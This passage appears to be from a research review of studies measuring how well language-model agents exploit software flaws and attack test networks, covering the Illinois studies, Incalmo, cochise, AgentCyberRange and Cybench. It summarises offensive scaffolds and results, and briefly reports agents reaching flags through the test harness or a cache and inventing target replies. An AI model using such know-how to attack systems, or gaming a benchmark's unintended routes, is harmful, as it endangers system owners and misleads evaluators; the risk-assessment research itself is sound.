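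Whether working exploit code is already online matters for judging risk. If it is, an agent mostly saves an attacker time or spares a beginner the trouble of getting the code to run. If it isn't, the agent supplies a skill few people have.

Newer models have passed a harder version of the test. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* ("N-day" is another term for a one-day vulnerability), Anthropic's researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models the changes made by 18 recent Firefox security patches, without the security advisories or internet access. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws, which ran against the browser's script engine rather than the full browser. For 21 flaws in the core of Windows, it also had Microsoft's short advisories, and it built eight complete exploits at about $2,000 each. These targets are much harder than most of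 those in the Illinois set. The results show that language models can write exploits without copying them, though they can't show whether GPT-4 did so in 2024.

The April study included existing tools as a baseline, which the February study had lacked, but the comparison was uneven. ZAP and Metasploit could not run on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. Fang and colleagues also write that these tools cannot exploit flaws on their own, while Henke says Metasploit already automates the exploitation of known flaws. Scanners also have to find flaws themselves, so their score of zero is better compared with the one flaw that GPT-4 exploited without a description than with the 13 it exploited when given descriptions.

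Outsiders could not easily check any of this, because the group withheld its prompts and offered them only on request. It had done the same in February, citing the custom in security research of describing an attack without detailed instructions, so OpenAI's request before the April paper supported an existing decision. Rohlf replied that the attacks were not new, that publishing the material would endanger nobody, and that defenders lose most from secrecy. In the group's February experiment, the prompt and the documents had made most of the difference between success and failure, so a team that tried to repeat the work and got a low score couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or its own prompt was worse.

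Google DeepMind published its own tests of language models' hacking ability in March 2024, with much weaker results than the Illinois studies. Fang and colleagues at Illinois guessed that the prompt explained most of the gap, but they could not be sure because DeepMind had not released the details of its agent.

### A team of agents

The single agent tended to stay with one type of attack, so the group tried giving each type to a different agent in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

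A planning agent first explores the website and picks out the pages and types of flaw that look promising. It passes instructions to a manager agent, which chooses among six specialists. Four each handle one type of web flaw, one operates the scanner ZAP, and one is a general web hacker. Each has its own prompt and five or six documents on its subject. The manager reads each specialist's report and can run that specialist again with more detailed instructions or try another. In one case, a specialist logged in to a website but stopped early and returned only a list of ideas. On its second attempt, it reached the administration page and planted a script, using a different flaw from the one in the catalogue. The researchers had supplied the login details, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

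The two versions of the paper report different results. The first gives a pass@5 of 53% on 15 flaws, or eight successes, although its tables list only 14 flaws. The revised version gives a pass@5 of 42% on 14 flaws, which must mean six successes. Dropping one flaw can remove at most one success, so at least one other result also changed. The first version also gives a success rate per attempt of 33.3% in its results but uses 18% in its cost estimate. The revised version gives 18%, and its lower numbers are the ones to use.

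Zhu and colleagues report most of their comparisons as ratios or charts. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit them.

| Attacker | Flaws exploited within five attempts, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| One agent, told the flaw and where it is | 11 |
| Full team, not told the flaw | 6 |
| Team without the documents | 5 |
| Team with general agents in place of specialists | 3 |
| Specialists chosen at random, without the hierarchy | 1 |
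| One agent, not told the flaw | 3 |
| MetaGPT, a general-purpose team of agents | 0 |
| ZAP and Metasploit | 0 |

A team without specialists did no better than a single agent, and specialists without direction did worse. The gain seems to have come from combining specialists with direction, but the counts are too small to be sure, since six versus three out of 14 flaws could easily be luck. The success rates per attempt, 18% for the full team and about 4% for the single agent, are better evidence, though the five attempts at each flaw aren't independent.

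The team design did not help every model. Two open-source models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, exploited no flaws in the same scaffold, and Llama refused in 31% of cases. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 did not improve the results.

Some earlier criticisms apply less to this study. The researchers checked that the agents did not look the flaws up online, and all 14 flaws became public after the stated end of GPT-4's training data. The agent specializing in SQL injection had sqlmap, one of the tools Rohlf had named in February. The baselines did not include sqlmap alone, so the tool may account for part of that agent's success. The set was also narrower than the April one because it contained only web flaws. Four of the 14 were also in the April set, and the April agent had exploited all four.

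### The dispute over "zero-day"

A zero-day vulnerability is normally unknown to the public, but all 14 flaws in the team study were in the public catalogue. Henke notes this, but questions the "zero-day" claim for a different reason, saying that the group gave its agents the official description of each flaw. Henke seems to be mistaken, because Zhu and colleagues report giving descriptions only to the single agent used as an upper limit for comparison. The team of agents had to find the flaws itself.

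The revised paper acknowledges that definitions of "zero-day vulnerability" vary, and defines it as a vulnerability unknown to whoever runs the system. The flaws did not strictly meet this definition either, since anyone running the software could have read about them. The experiment was still a fairly good simulation of an attacker who does not know about the flaws, because the model had probably not seen them in training and could not look them up.

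However, the test left out much of what makes real zero-days hard to find. The researchers knew that every target contained a flaw, that a person could exploit it, and that it belonged to a familiar type of web attack. Somebody looking for a new flaw in well-tested software knows none of this and may search for weeks without finding one. "Flaws the agent was not told about" would have been a more accurate term than "zero-days".

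Others used the term "zero-day" even more loosely. TechSpot applied it to the flaws in the April study, although the agent read a public description of each one, and wrote of a "publicly disclosed zero-day flaw". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's AI-generated entry *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) also calls these flaws zero-day vulnerabilities.

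### How the results spread

New Scientist covered the February paper, and the security writer Bruce Schneier posted its abstract on his blog without comment, under the title *AIs Hacking Websites* (Schneier, 2024). Kang told Adams that the attention was partly luck, because people with large Twitter followings had come across the work. In April, The Register, Axios, Tom's Hardware and Mashable reported the 87% figure within days.

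News sites drew opposite conclusions from the same results. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported in *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) that agents could exploit most public vulnerabilities in real systems. The sample of 15 can't support that claim. The article later quotes Kang as saying that the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". ITPro focused on the fall to 7% and concluded that people had exaggerated the danger. Some security specialists sided with the sceptics. On the mailing list Dailydave, Koshy (2024) recommended Rohlf's critique the day after it appeared, in a message titled *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*.

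Several accounts got basic facts wrong. Waters (2024), in the Campus Technology trade magazine article *UIUC Study*, attributed the 87% figure to the February paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, which had reported 73% on websites the researchers built themselves. IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* mistook the agent's 91 lines of code for part of its prompt. The university's own article wrongly called GPT-4 open source. It also said the tests had shown that agents were faster and cheaper than people, although the researchers had only estimated the time and cost for people.

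The press covered the first version of the team study. New Atlas ran the headline *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* and called the team "550% more efficient" than a single agent. But according to the article, the team exploited eight flaws and the single agent three, a ratio of 2.7. Coverage from 2024 still gives the higher success rate.

### What Kang asked of developers and governments

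By May 2024 Kang had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff about the research. He told Adams that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was also thinking about the issue, and that he hoped his work would inform decisions about it. He did not name any decision his work had affected.

He also proposed giving the public a limited version of models that could not do what his agents had done, and giving approved developers a less restricted one. Rohlf opposed the thinking behind such controls. He wrote that publishing this kind of research without supporting data reinforced a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for security and need controlling. In his view, they helped defenders far more than attackers. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the researchers and told The Register that the company was always working to make its systems more robust against such abuse.

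Kang disputed AI developers' own test results in an interview for IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024). He said that the leading companies' tests before release had found AI no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities, and that this was "not actually the case". He argued that testing a model as a chatbot understates its ability, because a person has to describe the website to it and passes on only part of what is there, whereas an agent can look at the site directly.

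## Agents attacking whole test networks

The Illinois agents attacked one application at a time, but intruders who want an organisation's data usually have to break into several machines in turn. From 2024, researchers at several universities tested whether agents could do this on networks of five to about fifty machines. Anthropic took part in one of these studies and later used the study's networks to test new models.

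### Why networks are harder

An agent attacking a network can't see most of the machines until it has broken into others that connect to them. A password it finds early may be useless until much later, and most of what it finds never helps. The attack also takes many steps, any of which can fail.

Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance of completing it is:

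0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If an attack requires every step to succeed, and the steps are independent, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right would fail in nearly two out of three 20-step attacks. In a 100-step attack, its chance of success would fall to 0.6%, and it would need to be 99% reliable at each step to raise that to about 37%.

Most mistakes don't end an attack, however. An agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and can try again. If it notices every failure and can retry each step once with the same odds, a step fails only when both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.0025. The chance of completing all 20 steps is then 0.9975^20, or about 95%. Noticing and repairing mistakes can thus matter more than avoiding them. But some mistakes can't be repaired. Happe and Cito point out that wrong password guesses can lock an account, and that a failed exploit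 can crash its target and close off other routes through that machine.

### After the break-in

In *AutoAttacker*, Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft studied what an attacker does after getting into a network. They noted that people still do most of this work by hand, and feared that language models could turn attacks on organisations from rare, expert-led operations into frequent, automated ones. They wanted to understand this risk before models improved further.

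The researchers set 14 tasks on a small virtual network of Windows and Linux machines. Five tasks needed a single technique, such as uploading a file to a victim's machine. The other nine combined several techniques, and one of them simulated a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock files and demand payment. For tasks that begin after a break-in, the researchers gave the agent a working connection to the victim's machine. The agent then worked without human help for up to 30 exchanges with the model.

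GPT-4 attempted each task three times at each of three randomness settings. At the least random setting, it succeeded in 41 of 42 attempts. The paper's text gives this as a perfect score, but its table shows only two successes in three attempts for one task. At each of the other two settings, GPT-4 succeeded in 39 attempts. GPT-3.5 succeeded in six of 42 attempts at the least random setting, and two versions of the open model Llama 2 completed no tasks. The simple tasks cost less than $1 each in fees, and the most expensive task with a published cost was the ransomware simulation, at about $4.

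GPT-4 needed a lot of preparation to reach these scores. The scaffold stored actions that had worked in earlier tasks so the agent could reuse them in harder ones. In the ransomware task, GPT-4 succeeded every time with this store and a short statement of the goal. Without the store, it failed all three attempts unless the researchers gave it a detailed description of what to do. So when GPT-4 succeeded, someone had already divided the job into parts, by writing the description or by choosing the easier tasks that filled the store. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could carry out known techniques on request, but weaker evidence that it could plan an attack on an unfamiliar network.

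Xu and colleagues also briefly discuss the danger that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might escape human control and harm people. The first papers on penetration testing had left this danger out. Xu and colleagues say they took it into account in designing their experiments, which they ran on an isolated network. They also suggest using AutoAttacker as a benchmark for research on defences.

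### Inside a simulated company

The Vienna group's next study used a more realistic network. Many companies manage their staff's accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory, which groups machines and accounts into domains. Happe and Cito used a free practice network called Game of Active Directory, with five Windows servers, three domains, simulated users and many deliberate weaknesses. Their agent, cochise, started on a machine inside the network, as if an attacker had already broken in, which penetration testers call an assumed breach.

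Happe and Cito wanted to know whether agents could make such tests affordable for small companies and charities. In a later report on how to repeat the experiment, they say they also hoped to alert AI developers to what their models could do, so that future models would have safeguards against abuse.

In the first version of the study, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, maintained the overall plan and chose each task. GPT-4o then carried it out by writing and running commands. The researchers supplied a list of likely usernames and some advice on tools, but did not intervene during the two-hour runs. They stopped after six runs, when two in a row had turned up nothing new.

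An account counted as compromised only when the agent had obtained a working password or equivalent credentials. Each of the six runs compromised at least one account, for a total of 11 compromises across five different accounts. Human testers in an assumed breach try to gain control of a whole domain rather than just individual accounts.

On average, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid, and one password-cracking program failed in 94% of uses because GPT-4o gave it data in the wrong format. Most of these errors only delayed the agent, which read the error messages and corrected its commands, installed missing programs, or switched to another tool. Its planning caused more lasting problems. In every run it got stuck on at least one task and kept returning to it, and it had an average of 6.5 promising leads left at the end of a run. When Happe and Cito used the cheaper GPT-4o for planning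 as well, attacks that needed several steps failed.

Unlike ordinary security scanners, the agent also read files on shared drives, recognised a password in one of them, and made up likely passwords to suit the people whose accounts it was attacking. Because the practice network is public, the agent might have remembered the answers. Happe and Cito searched the logs for signs of this, such as the agent using a password before it had any way of finding it, and saw none.

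The published cost is $17.47 in fees per compromised account. This is the average of the figures for six runs, weighted equally regardless of how many accounts the agent compromised in each. The six runs cost $138.93 in total, or $12.63 for each of the 11 compromises and $27.79 for each of the five distinct accounts. All three figures are well below the $100 to $300 that testing companies charge per hour. But the agent isn't necessarily better value, because a professional might compromise more than one account in an hour.

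Happe and Cito published a longer version with five combinations of models in a software engineering journal in August 2025. They concluded that agents could carry out assumed-breach tests at competitive cost, but needed human oversight because of safety concerns.

### Incalmo

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Singer, Jain and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built larger networks and tried to work out why models failed on them. The paper's first version, from January 2025, used ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. One imitated the network of Equifax, a credit-reporting company from which attackers stole a huge amount of personal data in 2017. Another was based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. In most of the networks, the agent had to find important data and copy it out.

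When three leading models wrote their own commands, their only success was in one attempt on one network, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied one of 25 files. PentestGPT, with a person entering its commands, got nothing from any of the ten networks. The researchers could not test o1 because OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from carrying out attacks, although the Vienna group was using o1 as a planner at about the same time.

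To locate the failures, Singer and colleagues described each network as an attack graph. The graph consists of states, such as having access to a particular server, and arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. A complete attack is a path from the starting state that passes through all the goal states. The Equifax graph has 246 states, and 48 of them are goals, one for each database. In the first trials, models reached at most 30% of the states in any network.

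Models made two main kinds of mistake. In a later analysis of the best existing scaffold, 47–90% of commands, depending on the model and network, were unrelated to any route to the goal. When the agent chose a useful task, it carried it out wrongly 6–41% of the time. A wrong exploit set the agent back more than it would have on a single machine, because it also kept it from finding anything behind the target machine.

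The group's solution was Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network. The model now gives one of five general orders instead of writing commands: scan part of the network, move to another machine, gain more control of a machine, search a machine for information, or copy data out. Ordinary programs that contain no language model then carry out the order. Incalmo also records what the agent has learned about the network and can suggest routes from the machines the agent already controls.

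In a later version of the paper, Singer and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4 with and without Incalmo on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. The model had five attempts at each network. Its targets were important machines or sets of data.

| Result | Networks with Incalmo, out of 40 | Networks without it, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a target in at least one attempt | 37 | 3 |
| Reached a target in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
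| Reached at least half the targets over five attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Reached every target over five attempts | 9 | 0 |

The paper's main result, the 37 networks in the top row, uses a generous measure that counts any network where the model reached at least one target in at least one attempt. On the strictest measure, the model with Incalmo fully succeeded in fewer than a quarter of the networks. It often stopped after reaching one target, although Incalmo could have shown it routes to others. The three networks where it reached no targets required scanning from inside as well as from outside. The models did not seem to understand that a network can look different when scanned from different places.

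Successful attacks were fast and cheap. In one network, agents took full control of 15 important machines in 12 to 18 minutes, and one agent copied all 48 Equifax databases in 54 minutes. The most expensive attempt cost about $15. But testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks could have cost $270,000 and taken 937 days, so the group ran the full comparison with only one model and one rival scaffold.

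Singer and colleagues then tested ten models on ten of the networks with parts of Incalmo removed. Without the record and the suggested routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Without the general orders, the models had to choose among 19 smaller ready-made actions, and none reached a target on any network. In another test, on three networks, Sonnet 3.5 had to do all the work of the ordinary programs itself and failed on all three.

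Incalmo's ordinary code therefore supplied most of the hands-on attacking skill, while the model decided what to do next. This also explains why small models with Incalmo did better than large ones without it. A university press release from July 2025, carried by Business Wire, credited the model with actions that it had directed but Incalmo's programs had performed. The release said the study's most striking finding was that a language model had replicated the Equifax breach, "autonomously exploiting vulnerabilities, installing malware, and exfiltrating data".

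The distinction matters less for judging what attackers could do, because such a layer only has to be written once and the Carnegie Mellon group decided to publish its own. The group told AI developers about the work in advance so that they could add safeguards.

### Anthropic's use of the networks

Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas was already a co-author of the January 2025 version of the university study. In its June 2025 post *cyber toolkits*, the company credits researchers from both Anthropic and the university with the work but does not say who approached whom. The university researchers wrote mainly about cheaper testing for defenders, while Anthropic began with the risk that models could make complex attacks possible for less skilled people. The post describes tests of six models on the original ten networks. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised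 four.

Later in 2025, Anthropic used the networks to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists "Incalmo cyber ranges" among the advanced risk tests for the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The news site CyberScoop reported that Sonnet 4.5 had "consistently outperformed" Sonnet 4 on the Carnegie Mellon networks, but that Anthropic still saw "a critical gap" in the new model's ability to run attacks mostly on its own.

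This is a clear case of a developer running a university test as part of a formal risk assessment. It is less clear that the university changed what Anthropic tested, because an Anthropic employee had helped with the study from early on. Incalmo made the networks more useful for comparing models. Without it, nearly every model scored zero in the first trials, so the results couldn't show which of those models was more dangerous.

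By January 2026, the layer was no longer always necessary. Anthropic's *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges* reported that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard, open-source tools. In the Equifax simulation, it copied out all the simulated personal information. According to a passage quoted in botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026), the model instantly recognised a published flaw and wrote an exploit for it without looking up the flaw or needing to revise the exploit. In one of the Carnegie Mellon trials, Sonnet 4 had tried and failed to write a correct exploit for a flaw in Apache Struts, the web software through which the real Equifax attackers got in. However, both the breach and the flaw are famous, so Sonnet 4.5's success is weaker evidence of how it would do with obscure software.

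The Vienna group's results also improved. Happe wrote in netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that a recent version of cochise, running on Google's small model Gemini 3 Flash, reliably took control of one or two of the practice network's three domains for less than two euros. A year earlier, a run had cost about $23 and yielded an average of two accounts.

Scaffolds may still make a large difference with recent models. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) tested nine models on the same practice network with a scaffold of 22 agents, each specialising in one kind of Active Directory attack. With the scaffold, the models covered 96–100% of the attack techniques, while three versions of Claude Opus working directly covered 21–54%. But dos Santos was testing his own tool, and its agents were written for the kinds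 of weakness that the network contains. Covering more techniques also doesn't necessarily make a model better at getting in, since an attacker may need only one working route.

### Networks without defenders

The main objection to all these results is that nobody was trying to stop the agents. Xu and colleagues turned off the antivirus software, and expected security products to catch most of what their attack tools did. Singer and colleagues had no defenders in their networks and used only known flaws. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of active defences, and adds that the researchers designed some of Incalmo's tools for these particular networks. An attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. The 37 successes out of 40 show how well a model can plan when suitable exploits are ready to use and nobody is defending the network.

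Much of what the agents did would have risked detection on a guarded network. Cochise got a third of its commands wrong and could carry on because nobody noticed. The main Carnegie Mellon measure is a form of pass@5, which counts a success if any of five attempts works, so it also doesn't account for defenders noticing the failures. Happe and Cito suggest that defenders could plant decoy accounts, which no real employee uses, to get early warning of such attacks.

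Realistic networks are hard to build, partly because companies keep the details of their networks secret. Singer and colleagues had to rely on public reports of past breaches and on common layouts. Happe cites the AI Security Institute's caution that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten only weakly defended systems, but adds that this "unfortunately, is most of them". He offers no figures, but if he is right, an undefended test network is a fair model of many real victims, though not of well-defended organisations such as a well-run bank.

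*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University in Shanghai, has since added some of the missing difficulties. It includes eight public test networks with 156 internal machines. The networks have several layers, so an agent can't reach every machine directly, and they include machines with no known weakness. Some also have antivirus software, other defences on individual machines, or honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder who touches them. A separate part of the benchmark tests the first break-in, with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications.

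Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a recent model with a scaffold. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex programming scaffold, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1% of the web tasks. More concrete hints, the most generous of which name the specific flaws in a network, raised these scores to 46.3% and 33.0%. In the Illinois study of April 2024, a description of the flaw had raised the number of successes from one to 13. Even with the hints, the system failed more than half the tasks inside the networks, so reaching the flaws and combining them must account for much of the difficulty.

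The overall score doesn't isolate the effect of the defences, because only some of the networks have them and the layouts are also more complicated than in many earlier tests. The agents' behaviour gives some indication, since they set off honeypots, left signs that could alert defenders, and often failed in attacks that needed several steps. Some agents also altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences, and some found real flaws that were not part of the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. A test with fixed routes and no defences could not have revealed these behaviours.

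## Cybench and other capture-the-flag benchmarks

Tests on whole networks, like those at Carnegie Mellon, are expensive to run. Capture-the-flag tasks are much cheaper, because contest organisers have already written them and a program can mark the answers. From 2023, university researchers turned contest tasks into benchmarks for language models. Two governments and at least two AI companies have used one of these benchmarks, Stanford University's Cybench, in their tests.

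### Tasks written for school students

*Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, introduced InterCode-CTF. The researchers thought agents might make very effective malicious hackers and wanted evidence of what agents could do. The benchmark has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Two of the researchers assembled the set in six hours. They kept only tasks they could solve themselves, which took them 3.5 minutes each on average, so the benchmark was easy from the start.

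GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks with a simple prompt and up to ten turns per task. It solved 20 of the 33 general tasks, but only 4 of the 19 cryptography tasks and none of the four that required exploiting a compiled program. It never solved a task after the fourth turn. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes, much as the Illinois agent did on real software.

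*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 1.0 on 81 of the tasks and that the model solved 24. This is an early example of an AI developer using a hacking test from a university. The set was still in use in September 2026, when *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) tested small models on it that people can run on their own computers.

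### University contests and better tools

In 2024, Minghao Shao and colleagues at New York University moved on to harder contests. One of their studies compared models working alone with models helped by a person. Another turned tasks from CSAW, a contest run by the university's students, into a public benchmark. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) judged one of that benchmark's top-rated tasks to be about as hard as a task from another contest that took the fastest human team 45 minutes.

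Results from the New York benchmark also gave an early sign of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's tasks or solutions in training. According to Zhang and colleagues, the New York group reported that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 CSAW final but scored no points on the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, but that alone would not easily explain a fall from above the median to zero.

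Members of the New York and Princeton groups then built an agent together, which Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues (2024) describe in *EnIGMA*. It gave the model interactive tools, including a debugger for pausing and inspecting a running program and a tool for holding a continuing exchange with a server. EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks and also outperformed earlier agents on the New York benchmark and Cybench. Abramovich and colleagues noticed that models sometimes invented the target's replies instead of interacting with it, and called this "soliloquizing".

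### Forty tasks and the fastest human team

*Cybench* appeared in August 2024 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its 40 tasks come from four contests held between 2022 and 2024: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from HKCert. Zhang and colleagues chose contests with recent, professional-level tasks and published solutions. Sixteen tasks are about cryptography and eight about web security, but only two are in the category for taking control of a machine or program through its flaws. A Cybench score therefore depends more on breaking faulty encryption than on taking over computers.

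The two earlier benchmarks rated difficulty by the points that organisers assigned to each task before the contest. Cybench uses a more objective measure, first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve a task. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Other studies have reused them, including *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which uses them to estimate the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

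The solve times are approximate. For each HackTheBox task, Zhang and colleagues used the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved every task, counted from the start of the contest. This can overstate how long a task took, because it includes any time the team spent on other tasks first and leaves out faster teams that did not solve every task. One of the HKCert times is partly a guess. The organisers announced the first solutions 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. Zhang and colleagues assumed from the task's easy rating that it had been released at the four-hour mark, so they recorded 52 minutes.

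Cybench also splits each task into subtasks, so an agent can earn partial credit. In the HKCert task whose solving time was estimated, a website requires several one-time passwords, but its code exposes a login and has a bug that lets a visitor bypass the passwords. Four subtasks cover the login and the bug, and the fifth is to find the flag. GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, including the flag.

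Agents sometimes found routes the designers had not intended. One agent entered the target server through the software that ran the test environment, and another read a flag left in a cache. Zhang and colleagues closed both routes. They also wrote a solution script for each task to make sure it was solvable.

### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, giving each one attempt per task. Agents working unaided had at most 15 steps, and those given the subtasks had five steps per subtask. Agents could see only their last three steps.

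| Model | Tasks solved unaided, out of 40 | Tasks solved with subtasks, out of 40 | Share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unaided score, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), while GPT-4o solved five. The models are hard to distinguish with so few tasks. By the Wilson formula applied earlier to the Illinois results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is consistent with a true success rate of about 9% to 32%, and GPT-4o's score is consistent with a rate of about 5% to 26%.

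How hard a task was for humans closely predicted whether the models failed it. No model working unaided solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken 136 times as long. This apparent limit was measured on agents restricted to 15 steps and a very short memory.

Zhang and colleagues tried other scaffolds with the two best models, giving each three attempts. With a continuing terminal session instead of separate commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight tasks unaided and 11 with subtasks, including one that had taken the fastest human team over two hours. The same change reduced GPT-4o's unaided score from seven tasks to four. GPT-4o often left out the newline that makes a terminal run a command, and in one attempt it needed eight more steps to correct the mistake.

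The top score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, is the most open to doubt about contamination because the model's training data ran to April 2024, after all four contests had released their tasks. Zhang and colleagues say it is difficult to determine how much this helped. Most of the other models' successes were on tasks published after their training data ended, so those models are unlikely to have seen the solutions.

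Scoring by flags alone does not show how close an agent came to solving a task. In one task with a flag split into several pieces, an agent that wrote down its reasoning at each step kept looking after it found one piece, while agents without this step submitted the piece as the answer. Subtask scores capture more partial progress. The model o1-preview solved nearly half of all subtasks but only a tenth of the tasks. However, subtask scores also favour models that answer more often. GPT-4o submitted answers to 49% of subtasks and o1-preview to 78%, but their submitted answers were correct at about the same rate.

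### A policy project with a funder's call behind it

Andy Zhang led the work on Cybench while he was a law student and a fellow of Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, which applies data science to law and policy, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins Cybersecurity Prize*. The Vienna and Singapore groups wanted to help penetration testers. Zhang and colleagues mention that use too, but their motives were closer to those of AI risk assessors. They write that "we critically need more evidence and data for informed decisions" about regulating AI, and they cite the US government's 2023 executive order, which urged people to develop such benchmarks.

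Zhang and colleagues note that the British institute AISI and OpenAI had already used contest tasks to assess risk, but with private task sets that outsiders could not run. To offer a public alternative, they released Cybench's code and data, whereas the Illinois group had withheld its prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could speed up the development of more dangerous hacking agents. They argue that similar code was already public, that the agents of the time could not do difficult tasks, and that nobody can reproduce results that depend on secret methods.

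Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding. In November 2023 the foundation had invited proposals for benchmarks of what agents could do in the real world. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects. Existing tests could not settle the disagreement. The foundation wanted tests that would help predict, for example, whether agents could replace people in common professions or "steal or destroy billions of dollars in economic value". It considered the objection that such benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but decided the benefits were greater. It closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants.

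Four grants for work on hacking add up to about $7.5 million, or 30% of the total. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,937,000 for a Stanford benchmark led by Percy Liang, one of Zhang's supervisors. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024, a month before Cybench appeared, so much of the work probably came before the award. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,077,350 for a New York University team whose leaders differ from those of Shao's group, $1,721,079 for the University of Maryland, and $800,000 for Kang's group at Illinois, whose earlier studies it had partly funded.

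Cybench matches much of what the foundation asked for in its call. The foundation wanted partial credit, a range of difficulties, and some tasks that would take an expert several hours. It also preferred tasks from real professions to artificial ones such as games, and contest puzzles fit that preference less well. These similarities don't prove that the call shaped the design, since good test designers might have made the same choices without it. The call also listed hacking and autonomy tests of the period that the foundation considered suitable models, including evaluations from Anthropic's safety framework, so at least some of the ideas behind the call came from a company that later used Cybench.

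### Who ran it

The British institute and its American counterpart used Cybench when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports this as a success of the 2023 call. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, three months after Cybench. SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks, gave Cybench a prize and also lists Anthropic as one of the benchmark's users.

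These are clear cases of other organizations using a university-built test in their risk assessments. AISI already used capture-the-flag tasks, so Cybench's main contribution to its assessments was probably the human solve times that Ghanem mentioned.

Amazon used Cybench for a formal release decision. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) reported a 7.5% improvement over the earlier model Nova 1.0 Pro. If this means percentage points, it is three more tasks out of 40. Most of the gains were on easy tasks, and the model needed guidance from a person for some of its successes. Amazon also tested the model manually on private HackTheBox challenges that had no published solutions. It concluded that the model remained below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, which a model reaches if it can help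 a non-expert find and exploit high-value flaws beyond what existing public tools allow.

Amazon's account of the near misses is less convincing. In one task, Nova found a flaw in a program and correctly mapped the relevant memory but never produced a working exploit. In another, it got the size of a stored value wrong and never reached the flag. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this pattern shows the model's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education and defensive analysis practices". A simpler explanation is that the model was not yet good enough. An agent that fails only at the last step could become dangerous with a slightly better model or a little human help, so such near misses are a reason for more testing.

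### From seven tasks to nearly all of them

By July 2026 the best models solved almost all the tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each model three times on 39 of the tasks, with a budget of up to $2.10 per attempt. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Success rate | Attempts refused, out of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 |
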